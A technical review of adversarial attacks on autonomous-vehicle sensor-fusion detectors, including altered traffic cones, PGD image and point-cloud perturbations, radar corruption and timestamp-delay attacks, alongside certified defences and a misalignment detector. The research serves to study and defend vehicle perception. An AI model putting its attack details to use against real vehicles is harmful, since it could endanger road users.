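*AdvMTO*, which ranked the sensors differently for BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, separates their effects in another way. It optimises the colours and surface of a simulated traffic cone, moving parts of the surface by at most 10 cm, then shows the altered cone to one sensor and the original to the other. No real cone could look like this, but the swap measures what each sensor's data contributes, without the accidental effects that remain after switching off a gradient.

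The cones stood about 6.5 m ahead in nuScenes scenes, at places where the detectors had found the original cone. The altered image alone hid 100% of them from DeepInteraction, and the altered LiDAR data alone hid 28%. With BEVFusion, the altered image hid 24% and the altered LiDAR data hid 64%, even though the image showed both the new colours and the new shape. The rooftop studies' finding that image features are the weak point therefore doesn't hold for every fusion detector.

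A clean camera image also gave BEVFusion little protection. Altering the LiDAR data lowered its confidence in the cone by 0.20 when the image was clean and by 0.19 when the image was altered too.

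## Both sensors tested in turn on several published detectors

*AdvMTO* changed only one small object in each scene. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, let the attacker change whole images and whole point clouds. They attacked BEVFusion and another camera–LiDAR detector, TransFusion, on the nuScenes validation data. The two detectors perform almost equally well on clean data, with an NDS of 71.4 for BEVFusion and 70.9 for TransFusion, but they had opposite weaknesses under attack.

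### Images before the proposals or after them

BEVFusion estimates depth for its image features and uses that depth to project them onto a top-down grid of the scene. It then merges this grid with the LiDAR features and proposes objects from the merged features. According to Zhu and colleagues, TransFusion proposes objects from the point cloud alone and adds image features afterwards.

An attack on the image can therefore stop BEVFusion from proposing a car. TransFusion makes the proposal before it uses the image, so the attack can only change the proposal's class, confidence or box.

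### Attacks on the images alone

Zhu and colleagues ran FGSM and ten-step PGD on the camera images with budgets of up to 8 pixel levels. (They also tested adversarial patches on objects, as did Cheng and colleagues, but those are a different kind of attack.) For comparison, they attacked five camera-only detectors, of which BEVFormer was the most accurate on clean images. Each cell gives mAP and then NDS:

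| Image attack | BEVFormer (camera only) | BEVFusion | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 / 47.9 | 68.5 / 71.4 | 67.2 / 70.9 |
| FGSM, budget 2 | 5.4 / 16.1 | 46.2 / 58.8 | 60.4 / 67.4 |
| FGSM, budget 8 | 6.6 / 17.3 | 50.6 / 61.4 | 61.4 / 68.0 |
| PGD, budget 1 | 1.6 / 11.7 | 30.7 / 50.1 | 48.7 / 61.4 |
| PGD, budget 8 | 0.2 / 3.6 | 7.5 / 36.1 | 28.3 / 51.3 |

Under FGSM with a budget of 8, BEVFusion lost 10.0 points of NDS and BEVFormer lost 30.6. Zhu and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that the point cloud makes fusion detectors more robust to image attacks.

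The direction of the result is right, but FGSM understates BEVFusion's vulnerability. All three detectors performed better under FGSM with a budget of 8 than with a budget of 2, even though an attacker allowed to change pixels by up to 8 levels could change them by only 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a highly nonlinear loss, which a single large step can overshoot. PGD takes smaller steps, and with the same budget of 8 it lowered BEVFusion's NDS by 35.3 points.

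Even that figure is mild compared with the loss in mAP, which was 89% for BEVFusion and 58% for TransFusion. For these two detectors, the five accuracy terms in the other half of NDS held up much better. Subtracting the mAP part from the published scores gives their sum, which can be at most 5:

| | BEVFormer | BEVFusion | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 2.94 | 3.72 | 3.73 |
| PGD, budget 8 | 0.35 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

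TransFusion lost more than half of its mAP, but its estimates for the objects it still detected were as accurate as before. This is consistent with a detector that takes its geometry from the LiDAR, where an image attack mostly damages classes and confidences. But accuracy was measured only on objects detected despite the attack, which may have been the easy ones.

TransFusion's mAP also stopped falling, at 28.2 with a budget of 4 and 28.3 with a budget of 8, while BEVFusion's dropped from 11.6 to 7.5. Perhaps an image that enters after the proposals can do only limited harm. Ten steps may also have been too few to use the larger budget.

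### Sixteen combinations of budgets

Zhu and colleagues then ran ten-step PGD with each of the sixteen combinations of four image budgets and four point-cloud budgets. BEVFusion was the weaker detector when they attacked only the images, as in the table above, and the stronger one when they attacked only the point cloud. When they attacked both, it tended to be weaker again.

This may seem odd, since BEVFusion's advantage against point-cloud attacks disappears once the images are under attack too. Zhu and colleagues explain it by the stage at which images enter. Suppose each sensor gives a car a score of 0.8 on clean data, and a detector proposes the car if the score it uses exceeds 0.5. TransFusion uses only the LiDAR score, while BEVFusion uses the mean of the two. The numbers are invented:

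| Attack | LiDAR score | Image score | TransFusion | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8, proposed | 0.4, missed |
| Point cloud alone | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4, missed | 0.6, proposed |
| Weaker attacks on both | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6, proposed | 0.4, missed |

A clean image helps BEVFusion propose the object despite the point-cloud attack, but an attacker who also controls the image can remove that help. TransFusion gets no such help from the image, so corrupting the image does no further harm at the proposal stage. Similarly, in the rooftop attacks on EPNet, an object's shape mattered much more once its colours had made the camera data misleading.

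Each comparison applies the same attack to two detectors, so it does not require comparing pixel levels with metres. The point-cloud results still depend on how well PGD works on laser points, and the detectors' ranking could change with another kind of attack. Chandorkar and colleagues found that LiDAR-only detectors with pillar grids resisted some perturbations well but were susceptible to injected points.

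### Is the proposal stage really the cause?

BEVFusion and TransFusion show that detectors with equal scores on clean data can have opposite weaknesses. The proposal stage may cause the difference, but this comparison can't establish that because the two detectors also differ in other ways. For example, BEVFusion's training included resized, rotated and flipped images, and TransFusion's did not.

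The top-down grid itself is a more serious alternative. Zhu and colleagues found that camera-only detectors with such a grid were generally more vulnerable to image attacks than similar detectors without one. They compared BEVFormer, which has a grid, with DETR3D, which doesn't. PGD with a budget of 1 distorted the extracted image features of both detectors about equally, with normalised errors of 4.80 and 4.75, so the researchers looked for the cause in the later stages. In BEVFormer, the attack activated parts of the grid where there were no objects, and the detector predicted false boxes there.

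BEVFusion places its image features on a grid of this kind and TransFusion does not, so the grid alone could explain BEVFusion's weakness to image attacks. The proposal stage also explains why BEVFusion resisted point-cloud attacks better, which the grid doesn't obviously do. But a detector that gave more weight to its images at any stage would also be weaker against image attacks and more resistant to point-cloud attacks.

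The version of TransFusion under test also matters. Bai and colleagues, who introduced the detector in 2022, describe an option called image-guided query initialization, in which the image helps choose where the detector looks for objects. With that option, the image would already influence the proposals.

Ku and colleagues built two versions of AVOD, one that uses the image in the proposal stage and one that does not. Attacking both would be a cleaner experiment because little else differs between them.

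Zhu and colleagues say that BEVFusion relies more on images than TransFusion does, not that it relies more on its cameras than on its LiDAR. In *AdvMTO*'s swap test, the altered LiDAR data harmed BEVFusion more than the altered image did. Image features can make camera attacks more effective without making the camera the weaker sensor.

### Noise and blur hide most of the weakness

Zhu and colleagues also applied twelve ordinary corruptions to the images, including noise, blur, changes in contrast and JPEG compression, all at level 3 of a standard severity scale. These don't depend on the detector, so they make a useful contrast with PGD. The table gives mAP:

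| Change to the images | BEVFormer | BEVFusion | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.5 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Zoom blur | 2.7 | 61.9 | 65.5 |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 15.7 | 62.8 | 64.4 |
| PGD, budget 8 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 28.3 |

Zoom blur was the most harmful corruption. It reduced BEVFormer's score to almost zero, so the blurred images can't have contained much that a detector could use, but BEVFusion's score fell by only 6.6 points. PGD with a budget of 8 lowered BEVFusion's score by 61 points. The clean LiDAR could make up for a useless image, but not for one designed to mislead the detector. AVOD had shown a milder form of the same problem when a white image hurt it much more than a black one.

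Averaged over the twelve corruptions, BEVFusion lost 2.9 points of mAP and TransFusion lost 0.8. BEVFusion even scored slightly higher than TransFusion under motion blur and pixelation. PGD with a budget of 8 produced a gap of 21 points between the two detectors. A developer who ran only the corruption tests would miss this difference and conclude that both detectors handle bad images well and perform about equally.

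Among the camera-only detectors, BEVDepth, which uses a top-down grid, scored higher under all twelve corruptions than FCOS3D, which doesn't use one. But under PGD with a budget of 1, BEVDepth's mAP was only 3.7, while FCOS3D's was 9.3. A buyer therefore can't use robustness to weather, dirt or a shaky camera to judge which detector would better withstand an attacker.

With a budget of 0.1, the optimised change harmed all three detectors in the table more than Gaussian noise did, although it altered no pixel by more than a tenth of a level. It is a useful measure of how sensitive the network is, but it isn't a practical threat because it would vanish if software rounded the pixels back to whole numbers.

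### Camera and radar attacks without gradients

Zhou and colleagues tested both inputs of five published camera–radar models in October 2026. RADIANT and CRN detect objects in 3D, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance of everything in the image. The attacker changes one sensor's input at a time, following a fixed procedure that uses no gradients or knowledge of the model.

The eight camera perturbations fall into three groups:

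- Gaussian, median and bilateral blur imitate dust or dirt on the lens, with windows of 15, 45 and 75 pixels.
- Vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational motion blur imitate an attack that uses sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser. The vertical and horizontal versions smear the image over 20, 50 and 80 pixels.
- An additional lens in front of the camera enlarges or shrinks parts of the image, at three focal-length settings.

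For the radar, Zhou and colleagues introduced errors of 50%, 100% or 200% in the measured distances, removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the points, or added 10%, 30% or 50% false points. The table gives mAP (higher is better) for the two detectors and mean absolute depth error (lower is better) for the other three models. The camera column shows the worst result from the eight perturbations.

| Model | Clean, camera tests | Worst camera result | Clean, radar tests | 200% distance error | 70% of points removed | 50% false points |
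|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (mAP) | 0.363 | 0.270 | 0.380 | 0.365 | 0.370 | 0.372 |
| CRN (mAP) | 0.473 | 0.353 | 0.575 | 0.530 | 0.559 | 0.537 |
| RC-PDA (error) | 0.831 | 2.851 | 0.884 | 1.069 | 0.920 | 0.906 |
| Cam&mmWave (error) | 2.037 | 10.786 | 2.037 | 2.307 | 2.091 | 2.072 |
| DORN (error) | 2.384 | 10.799 | 2.258 | 2.637 | 2.307 | 2.291 |

The clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests, most of all for CRN, so percentage changes are safer to compare than raw scores. The worst camera perturbation reduced both detectors' mAP by about 25%, while the worst radar perturbation reduced RADIANT's by 4% and CRN's by 8%. For the depth models, camera perturbations multiplied the error by 3.4 to 5.3, while radar perturbations raised it by at most 21%.

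The two detectors' losses of 25% probably understate how much a camera attack can do, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera, one of six on the nuScenes vehicle. At the strongest setting, seven of the eight camera perturbations left RADIANT with almost the same score, between 0.270 and 0.272. Different kinds of blur and distortion would hardly produce such similar scores unless they had all reached the same lower limit. That limit is probably the score that remains when the front camera contributes almost nothing and the other five work normally. If so, the clean radar did little to replace the missing camera, and an attack on all six would reduce mAP by far more than a quarter.

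The radar results show that the detectors depended little on radar. With 10% false points, both detectors scored slightly higher than on clean data, at 0.386 for RADIANT and 0.582 for CRN. Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly use the camera to find candidate objects, then keep only the radar returns that match one. A false return in an empty part of the road matches no candidate, so the detector drops it.

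As in TransFusion, the sensor that makes the proposals has the most influence, but here that sensor is the camera rather than the LiDAR. CRN also fits this pattern, but only weakly. It uses radar earlier than RADIANT does, to help place image features on a top-down grid, and it lost a larger share of its mAP than RADIANT at the strongest setting of each of the three radar perturbations. But with 70% of the radar points removed, the losses were almost equal, at 2.8% for CRN and 2.6% for RADIANT.

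None of these figures measures the worst case. A radar attacker with access to gradients could place false points where the camera image already gives weak evidence of a car, or shift the distances of the few returns that matter most. Gaussian noise lowered BEVFusion's mAP by 5 points and PGD lowered it by 61, so a small loss under a fixed procedure is a poor guide to the loss under an optimised attack. No such comparison exists for these radar inputs, where the gap could be smaller because the filters discard so many points.

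Radar's low leverage is also no reason to assume that LiDAR has low leverage. Radar measures an object's speed directly and works in fog, but its returns are sparse and often lack height, so designers tend to use it to supplement the camera. In a camera–LiDAR detector, the LiDAR often generates the proposals, alone or together with the camera. A detector that discarded every laser point the camera couldn't confirm would lose much of the benefit of having a LiDAR.

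### Gradient attacks on current detectors in 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies have tested attacks on each input of a camera–LiDAR detector separately. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published between 2019 and 2025, and found that most examined a camera, LiDAR or radar system in isolation and only a few dealt with fusion.

*AdvMTO* comes closest to a complete pair of tests, although it didn't optimise a separate object for each sensor. It used gradients to choose the cone's colours but picked the shape from a list of candidate deformations, because some steps in simulating the laser returns have no usable gradient. The LiDAR side of its attack was therefore less thoroughly optimised. Even so, changing only the shape hid 60% of the cones from BEVFusion, while changing only the colours hid 23%. With DeepInteraction, the figures were 34% for shape and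 100% for colour. A new shape also changes the image, so the swap test remains the better measure of each sensor's contribution.

Anyone testing a LiDAR attack on a current detector also has to choose how many laser sweeps the object appears in, and the study shows that this choice can change the measured effect. BEVFusion combines the latest sweep with nine earlier ones. When the simulation put the cone into the latest sweep only, altering the cone lowered BEVFusion's confidence from 0.33 to 0.19. When the cone appeared in all ten sweeps, each from the vehicle's position at that moment, the confidence fell from 0.44 to 0.18, nearly twice the drop for the same cone and detector.

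Earlier frames can act much like another clean sensor. *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with BEVDet4D, a camera-only detector that combines the current frame with the previous one. In the driving simulator CARLA, BEVDet4D's mAP for cars was 0.15 when only the current frame was attacked and 0.00 when both frames were. *AdvMTO* found a similar effect in BEVFormer. With the same altered cone in the current image, BEVFormer's confidence was 0.24 if the earlier images showed the original cone and 0.10 if they showed the altered one.

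Yang and colleagues also attacked DAL, a camera–LiDAR detector, with patches on the backs of vehicles and specially shaped objects on their roofs. Attacking the images alone left an mAP of 0.20 for cars and 0.13 for pedestrians, while attacking both sensors reduced both scores to zero. They conclude that an attacker has to attack every input to succeed completely.

These results don't establish that, because the comparison has no LiDAR-only attack and no clean score for DAL. The roof objects might have reduced the scores to zero without any help from the patches. The camera-only detector BEVDet scored only 0.22 for cars and 0.14 for pedestrians on clean data in the same simulator, so DAL's scores of 0.20 and 0.13 might be close to its normal performance or far below it. We can't calculate the camera's leverage without DAL's clean score.

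### Delaying one sensor

In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) tested both inputs of current detectors, but with the DejaVu attack, which only delays the data. A fusion system pairs each image with the laser scan whose timestamp is closest, so an attacker who relabels a scan from 163 ms as 183 ms can get it paired with a later image without changing any of the scan's points.

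When the camera and the LiDAR were delayed separately, MVX-Net and BEVFusion were both far more sensitive to a late LiDAR scan than to a late camera image. A network that tracks cars from frame to frame was more sensitive to camera delay, and delaying the camera by three frames cut the standard tracking score for cars by 73%.

The detection result probably reflects where the detector gets its box positions more than how easily it loses an object. If the LiDAR makes ten scans a second and the vehicle approaches a parked car at 10 m/s, a scan that is one frame late shows the car 1 m from its present position. For a car 4.5 m long, a perfect box around the old position overlaps the true one by only 64%, which is below KITTI's 70% threshold. In Shahriar and colleagues' examples, a late LiDAR scan shifts boxes toward the objects' earlier positions, and the detector misses some objects altogether.

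## Guaranteed bounds and input checks as defences

The only evidence for defences such as adversarial training and odd-one-out fusion comes from testing them against particular attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given input, no change within a set limit can alter the network's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. An input check offers no proof, but it can raise an alarm at run time when the sensor data looks wrong.

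### Why relying on a fragile source lowers the bound

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derived a bound for classifiers with two inputs. A separate encoder extracts features from each input, and a linear layer turns the combined features into a score for every class. If the network correctly chooses class y, an attacker has to close the gap between the score of y and the score of some wrong class j. The gap is

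$$h_y(x) - h_j(x) = c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta$$

The margin ζ₁ measures how clearly the features from source 1 separate y from j, c₁ is the weight the linear layer gives to this separation, and β is a constant. If an attacker moves source 1 by a Euclidean distance d, ζ₁ changes by at most τ₁d, where τ₁ is the margin's Lipschitz constant.

An attack of size d on source 1 can therefore reduce the gap by at most c₁τ₁d. To change the answer to j, the attacker needs

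$$d \;\ge\; \frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{c_1\tau_1}$$

If the attacker can change both sources, the denominator becomes √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²). When there are several wrong classes, each has its own bound, and the guarantee is the smallest of these.

When β is zero, the single-source bound is the sum of two terms, ζ₁/τ₁ + c₂ζ₂/(c₁τ₁). The first is the protection source 1 would have alone, and the second is the protection the clean source adds. A network that relies heavily on source 1 has a large c₁, which shrinks the second term. Yang, Wei and colleagues add that a network that can already classify well from source 1 learns little from the other source, so ζ₂ stays small too.

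In this invented example, source 1 is fragile (τ₁ = 2), source 2 is sturdy (τ₂ = 0.5), and ζ₁ is always 2:

| Network | c₁ | c₂ | ζ₂ | Bound, source 1 attacked | Bound, source 2 attacked | Bound, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 1.94 |
| Prefers the fragile source | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 16.00 | 1.33 |
| Same, with source 2 poorly learned | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 13.00 | 1.08 |
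| Prefers the sturdy source | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4.00 | 5.33 | 3.20 |

In the third row, the second source adds almost nothing to the 1.00 that source 1 would have alone, and an attacker who can change both sources gains almost nothing over one who can change only source 1. In the last row, the network prefers its sturdy source and has the highest bound against an attack on both, so preference isn't harmful in itself.

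The single-source bound measures each attack in the units of the source under attack, so unlike the joint bound, it does not need a common scale for pixel levels and metres. Both bounds use Euclidean distance, which makes them hard to apply to the pixel budgets in most of the detector experiments. Changing all 4.3 million numbers in a nuScenes image by one level moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 2,080 levels, so a certificate against that attack would need a radius at least that large.

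### Training to raise the bound

Yang, Wei and colleagues turned the bound into a training method, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT). They first changed the linear layer so that, within each source, the weight vectors for different classes have length one and are at right angles to one another. Separate weights then set how much each source counts toward each class. This lets them train the features and the balance between sources in two steps:

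1. Train the whole network with the usual classification loss plus a penalty that mainly enlarges the smaller of the two sources' margins.
2. Freeze everything except the weights that balance the sources, and adjust those to raise the average bound on the training data.

They tested CRMT on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of about 22,000 ten-second video clips showing 31 kinds of action. The inputs are pictures and sound. The table gives the percentage of clips that each network classified correctly, with PGD attacks of Euclidean size 1.0 on one input at a time:

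| Training | Clean | Picture attacked | Sound attacked | Picture missing | Sound missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Adversarial, on both inputs | 65.6 | 63.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 68.2 | 32.7 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
| CRMT plus adversarial | 76.2 | 69.8 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 62.6 |

CRMT tripled accuracy under attacks on the sound, the preferred and more fragile input, and raised clean accuracy by 11.5 points. Its network got 59.1% right from pictures alone, compared with 23.0% for the original network. The CRMT network had therefore learned much more from its less preferred input, which may explain the gains.

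But an attacked sound track still did far more harm than no sound. The CRMT network scored 32.7% with the attacked sound and would have scored 59.1% if it had ignored the sound. A larger margin in the clean source makes that source harder to outweigh, but the network still has no way to detect the corrupted source and leave it out.

The gains were smaller on UCF101, where the two inputs are a video frame and the motion between frames. Accuracy under a PGD attack on both inputs rose from 43.1% to 43.3%. Adversarial training alone reached 59.8%, and adding CRMT raised that to 60.2%. Kinetics-Sounds may have benefited more because its original network had relied so little on the pictures.

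The second step also has a drawback for anyone mainly worried about single-source attacks, because raising the bound for an attack on both sources can lower the bound for an attack on one. In the linear classifier with private weights of 1 and 3, a shared weight of 4 and a clean score of 6, splitting the shared weight evenly (2, 2) gives a joint bound of 1.41, compared with 1.34 for a (3, 1) split. But the smaller single-source bound is 1.66 under the even split, while both are 1.90 under (3, 1). Maximising the smaller single-source bound would match Kim and Ghosh's goal more closely.

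A CRMT network needs little extra computation to run, since it makes one prediction in the usual way. The guarantee is harder to obtain because it requires a reliable upper limit on τ for each encoder, and Yang, Wei and colleagues say the Lipschitz constant of the original margin is demanding to compute. If the estimate of τ is too low, the radius will be too large. The accuracies in the table were measured under particular attacks, so they are not guarantees either.

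All of this evidence concerns classification, and none of it involves LiDAR. The basic bound also assumes that the sources stay separate until the final linear layer, whereas most fusion detectors process the combined features through many more layers. Yang, Wei and colleagues extend the bound to earlier fusion by adding terms for the effect of each source on the other's margin. These terms enlarge the denominator, so mixing the sources early can lower the guarantee. They applied only the first step of their training method to a network of this kind, a transformer for video and sound. Accuracy rose from 22.8% to 23.7% under attacks on the sound and fell from 43.1% to 42.8% under attacks on the picture.

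### Voting over random samples

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) obtains a guarantee without requiring knowledge of the network's internal workings. The method repeatedly keeps a small random selection of elements, such as pixels, laser points or video frames, from each source and removes the rest. The network makes a prediction from what remains each time, and the method outputs the most common prediction.

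This works because an attacker who changes only a few elements can't affect a selection that contains none of them. Suppose a source has 1,000 elements, the attacker alters 50, and each selection keeps 10. The chance that a selection contains no altered element is

$$q = \binom{950}{10} \Big/ \binom{1000}{10} \approx 0.60$$

The attacker can therefore change at most 40% of the votes. In the worst case, all of those votes move from the winning answer to the runner-up. A vote of 95% to 5% could become 55% to 45%, which leaves the winner unchanged. A vote of 85% to 15% could become 45% to 55%, so the method can't certify it.

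With two or more sources, a selection is clean only if it avoids the altered elements in every source. If source i has nᵢ elements, of which the attacker may alter rᵢ and each selection keeps kᵢ, the certificate requires, apart from a tiny rounding correction,

$$p_A - p_B \;\ge\; 2(1-q), \qquad q = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. Each source has its own budget rᵢ, so there is no need to convert altered pixels into altered laser points. For a single-source attack, every other budget is zero and its factor in the product is one.

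This makes a single-source attack much easier to certify against. In the example, the winner needs a lead of about 81 percentage points. If the attacker could also alter 50 of 1,000 elements in a second source, only 36% of the selections would be clean, and the required lead would be 129 points, which is impossible.

Wang, Fu and colleagues can't run the network on every possible selection, so they run it on 100 random ones and calculate cautious limits for the vote shares. They allow a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong, so the guarantee is statistical. The small number of votes also limits what the guarantee can cover.

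Their test on emotion recognition shows this limit. Each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each selection keeps 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames. When the attacker could alter 8 frames of each kind, MMCert guaranteed correct answers for more than 40% of the clips. With 10 of each, it guaranteed none, because the formula then requires a lead of about 93 points and 100 unanimous votes establish a lead of at most 92. No network could have passed with so few votes, so this result doesn't show that the network was easy to fool. If the attacker altered 10 video frames and no audio, the required lead would be only 78 points.

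### Certified road segmentation

The driving test used KITTI Road, where the network labels each pixel as road or not road. Wang, Fu and colleagues trained the network on 231 frames and tested it on 58. It combines a colour image with a depth image, both 375 × 1,242 pixels. Each selection kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. They trained the network on similarly sparse inputs because the usual training gives low accuracy when so much of the image is missing.

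The MMCert experiments measured certified pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that the network is guaranteed to label correctly under any attack within the budgets. They compared MMCert with randomised ablation, an earlier method that draws 10,000 pixels from the two images pooled together. MMCert did better for every combination of budgets tested, and also on two other certified segmentation scores, partly because it can sample each source at a different rate.

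The budgets were very small, however. Even if every possible selection gave the same label, the formula would allow at most 35 altered colour pixels or 322 altered depth pixels when the other image is clean. With 100 votes, the limits are lower. Thirty-five pixels make a 5 × 7 patch, much smaller than a painted object on the roof of a nearby car. A PGD attack that changes all 465,750 pixels by one level far exceeds these limits, although each change is too small to see.

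The sampling rates also determine which sensor gets more protection. If each selection kept 5,000 pixels from each image, the limit would be 64 altered pixels in either image. Wang, Fu and colleagues found that sampling fewer pixels from the depth image worked better when the attacker could alter more depth pixels. A developer therefore has to decide in advance which sensor an attacker is more likely to reach. The linear model involved a similar choice, because protecting one sensor meant exposing the other.

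Moving one laser point can change many pixels of an interpolated LiDAR depth map and so use up much of a budget that counts altered pixels. Sampling the laser points before making the depth map would avoid this, and the theorem allows an attacker to add or delete elements as well as alter them.

Wang, Fu and colleagues don't report how the undefended road network scored on clean data, so the defence's effect on clean accuracy is unknown. It could reduce accuracy substantially, because each prediction uses less than 2% of the colour pixels and about 0.2% of the depth pixels. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of votes. With 100 votes for each of the 20 sweeps a second from a nuScenes LiDAR, the network would have to run 2,000 times a second.

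### From labels to boxes

Neither guarantee covers a full camera–LiDAR 3D detector. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* lists MMCert as the only certified defence for perception with several kinds of input, but it gives the wrong datasets for MMCert, so it is weak evidence that no other such defences exist.

Extending MMCert to detection would require changes to the method as well as more computing power. In segmentation, every pixel has one label, so the votes are easy to count. A detector returns a varying number of boxes in slightly different places from one selection to the next, so the method would need a rule for deciding which boxes refer to the same car. It would also have to guarantee that enough of each box overlaps the true one.

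Sparse laser data is a further obstacle. In the laser-injection experiment on MVX-Net, 200 false points hid 99% of the cars. If an attacker could add 200 points to a sweep of 70,000, MMCert's formula for added elements would limit each selection to about 240 points. A car with 300 laser points would have about one left on average. The camera might still find the car, but the LiDAR would contribute very little to measuring its position.

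### Checking whether the sensors are in step

MMCert's guarantee also doesn't cover a delayed laser scan, because nearly every point differs from those in the scan that should have arrived. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) presents AION, an add-on for existing fusion systems that checks for the delay itself at run time.

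AION uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching inputs similar features and mismatched inputs different ones. The features are also meant to change smoothly over time. AION then compares recent camera and LiDAR features using dynamic time warping, which finds the best match between two sequences while keeping each in order. The fifth image should match the fifth scan if both sensors are on time, but the scan labelled sixth if the LiDAR data is one frame late. AION calculates a misalignment score from such shifts.

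Shahriar and colleagues report that, on KITTI and nuScenes, AION detected attacks on the camera's timing with an average AUROC of 0.9493 and attacks on the LiDAR's timing with an average of 0.9495. An AUROC of 0.95 means that a randomly chosen attacked example gets a higher misalignment score than a randomly chosen clean one 95% of the time. AION detected delays to either sensor about equally well, although the 3D detectors MVX-Net and BEVFusion had been far more sensitive to a late LiDAR scan. For most attacks on both sensors together, the AUROC was 0.9195.

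These figures measure how well AION recognises an attack, not how well a 3D detector works afterwards. The developer still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm and what the car does next. If AION checked 20 scans a second and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise 720 false alarms an hour. Requiring several suspicious scans in a row would reduce that number, but would give a short attack more time to work.
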